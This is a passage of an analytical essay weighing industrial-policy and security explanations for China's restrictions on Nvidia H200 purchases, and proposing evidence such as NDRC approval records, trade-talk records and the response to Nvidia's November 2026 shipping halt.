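The NDRC's reasons for approving or rejecting individual H200 purchases would be the most useful evidence. If the NDRC mostly asked whether a Chinese chip could do the work, that would favour the industrial explanation, while questions about networks, firmware and the sensitivity of the data would favour the security explanation. A record of the trade talks could show whether Chinese negotiators ever offered to admit Nvidia's chips in return for concessions, and which ones.

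Future decisions would also help distinguish between these explanations. If Washington offered a Blackwell chip and Beijing quickly accepted it, the claim that Beijing had been holding out would be much more plausible. If Chinese factories caught up with demand and officials then cut the quotas for Nvidia's chips, the cuts would be hard to explain as anything but industrial policy. Nvidia could test the security explanation by letting Chinese customers block firmware updates they had not approved, which should reassure officials if they feared only a remote shutdown.

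Nvidia unintentionally created a test of Beijing's motive in November 2026, when it stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and left Beijing with less to gain from refusing them. If Beijing had been refusing the chips as a negotiating tactic, it would now have good reason to release the H200s in Hong Kong before Nvidia sold them elsewhere, while officials protecting Chinese chipmakers could let those sales happen. No large release appears to have followed by early December, less than three weeks after Nvidia announced the halt.
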